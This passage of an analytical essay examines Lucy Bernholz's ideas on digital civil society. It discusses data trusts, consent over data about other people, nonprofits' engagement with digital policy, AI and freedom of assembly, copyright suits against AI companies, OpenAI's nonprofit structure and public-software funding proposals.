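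This seems to conflict with what she told Nienhaus, that data is "a fundamentally different thing". Both claims can be true if a resource's nature determines what can go wrong with it and its governance determines whose interests prevail. Too many cows will ruin a pasture, so its users must ration grazing. Any number of researchers can study the same 1,000 bills without using them up, so rationing is pointless, but the donors need a say in who gets a copy.

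Bernholz accepts that managing something in common is not the same as pursuing the common good. A landlords' association could be perfectly democratic and still run a blacklist that harms tenants. But her claim that the common good depends on common management is too strong. The US government runs the GPS satellites, and people all over the world navigate by them with no say in their management. She could reply that a government can withdraw what it provides, as the environmental archivists feared. That is a good reason to want shared control, but it doesn't show that shared control is the only way to serve the common good.

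By her test, the broadband bills were not fully a common good either. Donors supplied the bills, but Consumer Reports analysed them and wrote the recommendations, including support for city-run networks. Donors who disliked that idea could not withhold their bills, because they had already sent them.

Bernholz wrote in the Blueprint for 2023 that nonprofits "rarely make democratic decisions about anything" and that data needs a new form of organisation. One candidate is the data trust. In an ordinary trust, someone hands property to trustees, who have a legal duty to manage it for the beneficiaries. RadicalxChange notes that data trusts build on this law. Donors would hand their 1,000 bills to trustees under a document that sets the purpose, such as research on broadband prices. A charity would apply to use the bills, and the trustees would compare its plans with that purpose. If they fit,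 the trustees could let the charity run its analysis on the trust's system. If the trustees sold the bills to a broadband company instead, the donors could take them to court.

With this arrangement, two charities could each learn from all 1,000 bills without holding a copy, which removes the extra risk in the example above. The trust still has to keep the bills somewhere, quite possibly on a vendor's servers. In many legal systems it is also unclear whether data is property that a trust can hold, so some designs have people transfer their legal rights over the data instead. Permission Slip already does a little of this, but it is an agent that carries out each user's instructions, whereas trustees decide for the whole pool.

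### Data about other people

A deeper problem with individual consent than hard-to-find links is that one person's data can reveal facts about others. A broadband bill may name a flatmate. Genetic data, the publisher's own example of a donation, reveals something about parents, siblings and children, none of whom signed the form. Even without names, a reader can estimate from the bills of a town with one provider roughly what the neighbours pay. If a donation always includes facts about other people, no number of individual consents can settle whether its use is fair.

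In the 2023 edition, Bernholz writes that data is a "we" thing and not a "me" thing, and points out that her text messages implicate everyone she writes to. She draws on Jasmine McNealy, who describes data as representing relationships, and on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that laws built around the individual will never account for harms that fall on many people. Viljoen would have democratic institutions weigh the competing interests of everyone the data affects.

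Collective control addresses part of the objection. A group can refuse a use that each member might have accepted if asked alone, and it can set limits on behalf of people who never read consent forms. But a vote among the 1,000 donors would still leave out the flatmate and the neighbours. Extending the vote to everyone affected means deciding who they are, and for genetic research that group could be very large and hard to define.

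If a data collective decides by majority, the minorities for whom Bernholz wants civil society to be an outlet could be outvoted there too, even over records about their own bodies or homes. In a passage Bernholz quotes, Viljoen says democratic governance must settle which public should decide and how to protect minorities. Bernholz doesn't answer either question. The most workable arrangement would probably let each person refuse to contribute and let the group forbid uses that individuals have agreed to. Even then, a genetic donor's sister would have no veto unless she were specifically given one.

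"Very little data is now governed this way," Bernholz wrote in the 2023 edition, referring to companies, governments and nonprofits. The same edition predicted that data trusts and similar bodies would soon dominate digital civil society, but acknowledged that the experiments were small and scattered and that nobody knew what revenue models would work. Two years later she was still describing experiments and knew of no central list of data-donation projects. She wrote that good resources on data governance were little known and costly to keep up to date. The Better Deal for Data, an effort by the nonprofit TechMatters to get organisations to adopt common commitments on data, had taken years to put together and was struggling to attract support.

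Money is one likely reason. An organisation has to pay for careful data governance every year, and the main benefit is preventing harm, which is hard to show a funder. Consumer Reports said it transferred Permission Slip to DeleteMe because of the company's expertise and focus, and did not mention cost. But it had introduced a paid version of the app in October 2024, less than two years before the transfer.

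## Civil society in digital and AI policy

Consumer Reports could build Permission Slip only because a California law lets people appoint an agent to handle their data requests. Nonprofits therefore have a stake in laws that may never mention them. In the Blueprint for 2019, Bernholz generalizes the point: "Digital policies are civil society's policies." She complains that civil society mostly lobbies on tax, corporate and charity law, and leaves internet policy to a few specialist groups.

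### How digital laws affect a tenants' association

The 2019 edition matches each right that people need in order to act together with areas of digital policy, but it says little about how the effects come about. Imagine a tenants' association in a dispute with its landlord:

- Broadband access: The association meets by video because its members work different shifts. If no company has laid cable on a member's street, she can't take part.
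- Net neutrality: Without such a rule, an internet provider could charge websites for faster delivery. The association can't pay, so its own site loads slowly and it moves its discussions to a large platform that can. A federal appeals court struck down the national US rules in January 2025.
- Intellectual property: The association posts a video containing a few seconds of the landlord's advertisement, and the landlord files a copyright complaint. The platform takes the video down. If the association objects, US law has the platform wait at least ten business days before restoring it, and the council may have voted by then.
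- Consumer privacy: An app on members' phones sells their locations to a data broker. The landlord buys the records and works out who came to the last meeting.
- Surveillance law: Police at the association's march use a "stingray", a device that imitates a mobile phone mast, to collect identifying numbers from every phone nearby. If the law doesn't require a warrant for this, people with something to lose may stay at home.

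Bernholz is right that these laws affect people's ability to associate, but so do bus timetables and the price of meeting rooms, and nobody expects every charity to lobby on those. Her rule is about priorities, and her later writing complicates it. The most immediate dangers she describes in the 2025 edition are state laws against protest and a proposal to let the US Treasury revoke nonprofits' tax status. Nonprofits that had stopped following tax law to study net neutrality would have been badly placed to fight the Treasury proposal.

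A food bank probably shouldn't do either job itself. Bernholz's complaint applies better to the national associations that lobby for nonprofits, which could hire someone who understands telecommunications law.

### Why few nonprofits work on digital policy

In 2019 the Digital Civil Society Lab studied how digital rights groups and other nonprofits work together in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Bernholz, Ozer and colleagues (2020) drew on 31 interviews, 12 workshops and focus groups, and sessions at 19 other events for *Integrated Advocacy*. They also read organisations' public statements to map who worked on which issues, and surveyed 36 people in the United States who had missed the workshops.

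Of the 21 digital policy organisations that answered, 17 had joined a campaign or coalition with groups outside digital policy. Only 18 of the 39 other organisations had joined one with digital policy groups. Part of this gap may arise because there are far fewer digital rights groups than other nonprofits. Every mixed coalition needs at least one, so the same few will join repeatedly. More than a hundred organisations joined the coalition behind San Francisco's 2019 ban on the city government's use of face recognition, including groups that work on homelessness and reproductive rights.

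Bernholz and colleagues say that their sample is not representative. They looked for organisations that had already joined digital policy coalitions or received money from funders interested in the subject, so 18 out of 39 is probably too high for nonprofits in general. The same caution applies to the claim in Stanford PACS's *New Report Charts Path Forward for Digital Civil Society* (2020) that organisations almost universally knew digital issues affected their work.

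The finding about national associations depends less on the sample. Across the four regions, the study found only one national association with a sustained commitment to digital policy, the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations. When the others offered members anything on technology, it was often a conference session promoting a vendor's products.

The interviews suggest some reasons. Digital rights groups tended to talk about what companies and governments collect, while nearly half of the other nonprofits raised data ownership, often meaning ownership of the data they held themselves. The two groups also used different vocabularies. One participant recalled a meeting where the organisations took two days to start speaking the same language, "and by then we were wrapping up".

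The study sorts organisations into three groups and recommends different support for each. "The Affected" know that digital policy matters to them but not what to do about it, and need general funding, training and help with their own data. "The Energized" are ready to campaign but lack allies, so funders should pay for regular meetings where they can meet potential allies. "The Core" are coalitions that already win policy fights. They need funding that lasts beyond a single campaign, and time to teach the other two groups.

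The best precedent is a forum that the Ford Foundation has funded since 2011. It began with four civil rights organisations and six that worked on media or technology, and by the time of the study it had more than 30 members and 13 working groups. Members spent the early years mostly getting to know each other. The forum always met in Washington, which made it hard for distant groups to attend.

Participants did not ask for more technical staff of their own, and community groups did not name data trusts as a priority, although Bernholz has promoted them for years.

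Better introductions will not settle every disagreement, however. If digital policies are civil society's policies, civil society groups will often disagree about them. In 2018 campaigners in the UK proposed a legal "duty of care" that would make social media companies liable for harm to users. Children's safety groups largely welcomed it, while some privacy and free speech groups thought it so vague that it could increase the harm. Both sides understood the proposal well enough. Bernholz had noted a similar conflict in the 2019 edition, between community groups' need for population data to argue for services and the privacy of the people in that data.

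### Assembly in systems that sort people

Bernholz also argued in 2018 that the debate about social media had focused on free speech and neglected association. Toussaint Nothias, a media scholar at New York University, and Bernholz address association in *AI and Assembly* (2025), an open-access collection. Its contributors include lawyers, social scientists and people who audit algorithms.

One of the threats they identify is "clustering people without consent". Suppose a company holds records on 10,000 residents of a city, showing where they go, what they read and what they buy. Its software groups people with similar records. One cluster of 400 includes many people who read about rent and have visited the housing court. None of them has joined anything, and most have never met. They can't see the cluster, so they can't leave it or use it to find each other. But the company can sell access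 to it, a landlord can avoid letting flats to the people in it, and the police can watch them as though they were an organisation.

Sorting people into a cluster does not assemble them, and the harm to assembly comes from how someone uses the cluster. Insurers have put young drivers in one risk class for decades, and few people think this violates the drivers' freedom of association. But the 400 people may become afraid to meet if police question them, and they may not discover that they have the same landlord if a platform never shows them each other's posts. The objection is therefore strongest against clusters that affect who can find whom or who gets watched, and fairly weak against those used to choose which shoe advertisement people see.

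This is also the reason to look beyond speech and censorship. The Digital Civil Society Lab's description of the project defined what is at stake as the ability "to identify, gain access to, and mobilize others". A platform could leave up every word the tenants post and still keep them apart through its ranking. Face recognition at a march doesn't silence anyone, but it gives the authorities a list of who came.

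The weakness of this approach is legal. In the United States, the constitutional freedoms of speech and assembly restrain governments, not companies, so tenants who sued a platform over its ranking would fail on that ground. Without new statutes, the argument would have little effect on companies. It can have more effect on police surveillance, where the Constitution already applies.

The collection also covers people who organise in response to AI. Rideshare drivers in London have campaigned for fair pay, activists in East Africa have called for the protection of biometric data such as fingerprints, and communities in the United States have audited algorithms.

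### Whether a platform is like a park

In *Illusions of Agency?*, a chapter of the collection, the legal scholar Michael Hamilton (2025) questions the comparisons between platforms and physical places that people usually make when they argue for assembly rights online. Advocates have likened privately owned platforms to shopping malls, nature reserves, libraries and soap boxes. Hamilton thinks human rights law should look instead at finer differences between the participants, the spaces, the algorithms that order them and the ways AI can interfere.

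Bernholz herself compared debates over data trusts to older ones about parks and libraries in the 2019 edition, and took up the common description of social media as the new public square. The comparison is useful for thinking about ownership, since a company that owns a park can close it. It is misleading about what users can see. People in a park all see roughly the same crowd and can estimate its size, but a social media platform's software shows each person a different selection of the crowd, and nobody outside the company knows how many people it has left out.

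It is also hard to tell which participants are people. Hamilton's examples are "astroturfing" (faking grassroots support) and chatbots that take part in online assemblies. Suppose 1,000 accounts join an online protest and one campaigner's software runs 600 of them. The campaigner and the other 400 people all still have the same right to assemble, but he has no obvious right to be counted 600 times. Hamilton writes that the case law on assembly has never properly dealt with this.

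Bernholz wants people to be able to enter and leave digital spaces, choose whether to identify themselves, and act without constant surveillance. These demands make sense for a platform whether or not it resembles a public square. But letting people stay anonymous is in tension with keeping out bots, because the simplest way for people to prove they are human is to show who they are, and a protester may have good reasons not to.

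### Copyright suits against AI companies

In the 2025 edition, Bernholz expects civil society to help set boundaries on AI companies' use of data, and mentions copyright suits as one early method. The results since then are mixed. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training on books was fair use, or copying that the law allows without permission. One of them added that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

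In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, leaving open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is infringement. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026) describes the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft as still pending.

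The suits have therefore made one way of acquiring books very expensive, but they have not stopped companies from training on text. Even complete victory would only partly help civil society. Copyright protects what people write, draw or record, so a win would give a nonprofit some control over its published reports. But copyright doesn't cover facts about a person, so a win would not help a client whose immigration history appears in a case file or a tenant whose location a broker sold.

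Stronger copyright can also hurt the kind of organisation Bernholz wants to protect. The Internet Archive, one of her examples of a digital commons, lost a lawsuit to publishers in 2024 over its lending of scanned books. Privacy law fits her concerns better because it centres on the person the data describes.

### OpenAI's mixture of nonprofit and company

Bernholz wants civil society to stay distinct from business through its organisational forms, and OpenAI is the most prominent case of an organisation that mixes the two. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove the company's directors.

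On paper, a nonprofit still controls OpenAI, which did not become the ordinary company many critics had feared. But at the outset nearly the same people sat on the nonprofit's board and the company's, which makes it hard to imagine one overruling the other. Most of the foundation's wealth is also in the company's shares, so slowing the company down for the public's sake would cost the foundation money it could have given away. This is close to the worry in *Good Fences* about mixing sectors, at a scale that would have been hard to foresee in 2013. The legal form gives the public a basis for holding the directors to account, but whether it restrains them will become clear only when protecting safety or the public benefit is expensive.

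### Can AI help repair democracy?

"Artificial intelligence will not save us," Bernholz writes in the 2025 edition. Her reasons are that the digital systems that made AI possible have already helped destroy an informed public, and that a few companies control AI at a time when corporate and government surveillance have more or less merged. She quotes the historian Jill Lepore, who describes how targeted messages gradually replaced face-to-face politics from the 1960s on, while Americans became lonelier and angrier. Lepore notes that forces beyond technology also drove the change.

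The first reason is weak, because something can grow out of a harmful system and still be useful. The second is better, but it is an argument about who owns AI. Bernholz was more hopeful in the 2019 edition, where she wrote approvingly of scholars and activists imagining how AI could strengthen self-government.

The best opposing case comes from experiments on how people argue. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had small groups in the UK write down their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello and colleagues (2024) had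 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Outside the laboratory, Taiwanese volunteers and officials consult the public on new laws through a project called vTaiwan, which Bernholz mentions in the 2019 edition as a new form of civic participation. The project has used Polis, a program that asks people to agree or disagree with short statements, groups those who vote alike, and shows everyone which statements have support across the groups. This is clustering too, but people know they are taking part, can see the groups, and can use the result to look for a compromise. The technique that threatens the 400 renters can therefore also help people deliberate, depending on who runs it and who sees the output.

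These results show that AI can improve particular conversations among people who agreed to have them, but not that it can repair a country's politics, where many participants would rather win than agree and can use the same tools to mislead. Google DeepMind, which ran the mediation experiment, is part of one of the companies Bernholz worries about. Her sentence is defensible if it means that AI alone will not rescue democracy. It is too sweeping as advice, because a town council that wants to consult its residents might do well to try something like Polis.

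### Proposals that could become law

Bernholz says that civil society needs, but lacks, a global infrastructure that protects people's rights. She had tried to make this idea more concrete in the autumn of 2020, in three online workshops that drew more than 300 people. *Reclaiming Digital Infrastructure for the Public Interest* (Bernholz, 2020) summarises the discussions.

The proposal closest to legislation came from the scholars Todd Davies and John Gastil, who wanted a Corporation for Public Software to fund open software and its upkeep. They modelled it on the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to American public radio and television stations. The proposal addresses a real problem, since *Integrated Advocacy* describes a "vast graveyard" of nonprofit software that failed for lack of steady funding. The workshops' list of next steps included introducing and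 passing a bill.

Workshop participants raised two good objections. A single funder might centralise what it was supposed to spread out, and a body that depends on government money needs protection from the government. The second objection became much more serious in July 2025, when Congress took back the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's funding. The corporation announced its closure the following month. Anyone reviving the proposal would need a source of money that Congress can't cancel so easily. One suggestion from the workshops was to redirect the licence fees that universities and libraries already pay for commercial software.

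Another idea was a 1% tax on "surveillance advertising", which targets people using data about their behaviour. It came up alongside the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman's plan for many small social networks, each with between 20 and 20,000 users who set their own rules. American internet advertising brought in about $259 billion in 2024. If half of that were taxable, the tax would raise roughly $1.3 billion a year, more than twice what the Corporation for Public Broadcasting used to receive. The rate is clear enough for a statute, but legislators would have to define the tax base, for example by deciding whether an advertisement that responds only to the words someone has just typed into a search engine is surveillance.

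Bernholz cautioned that community-run networks built on civil society's principles could reproduce its failures, since civil society includes extremist groups and rich funders can capture it. A law that funded small networks would need a rule about which ones to refuse, and that would give the government a say in which groups deserve support.

San Francisco's ban, which passed, is much narrower than any of these. It barred the city's own departments from using one technology, so it needed no new institution and very little money. A warrant requirement for stingrays would have the same advantages. A law against selling location data would be harder to enforce because it would apply to thousands of companies, but legislators could at least define the forbidden act.

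Bernholz's larger idea, that people should hold the data they generate in common, is far from this stage. In the 2019 edition she calls it a thought experiment and says it isn't meant to settle the details. A bill would have to settle them, starting with which data it covers and what happens to the companies that hold that data now.
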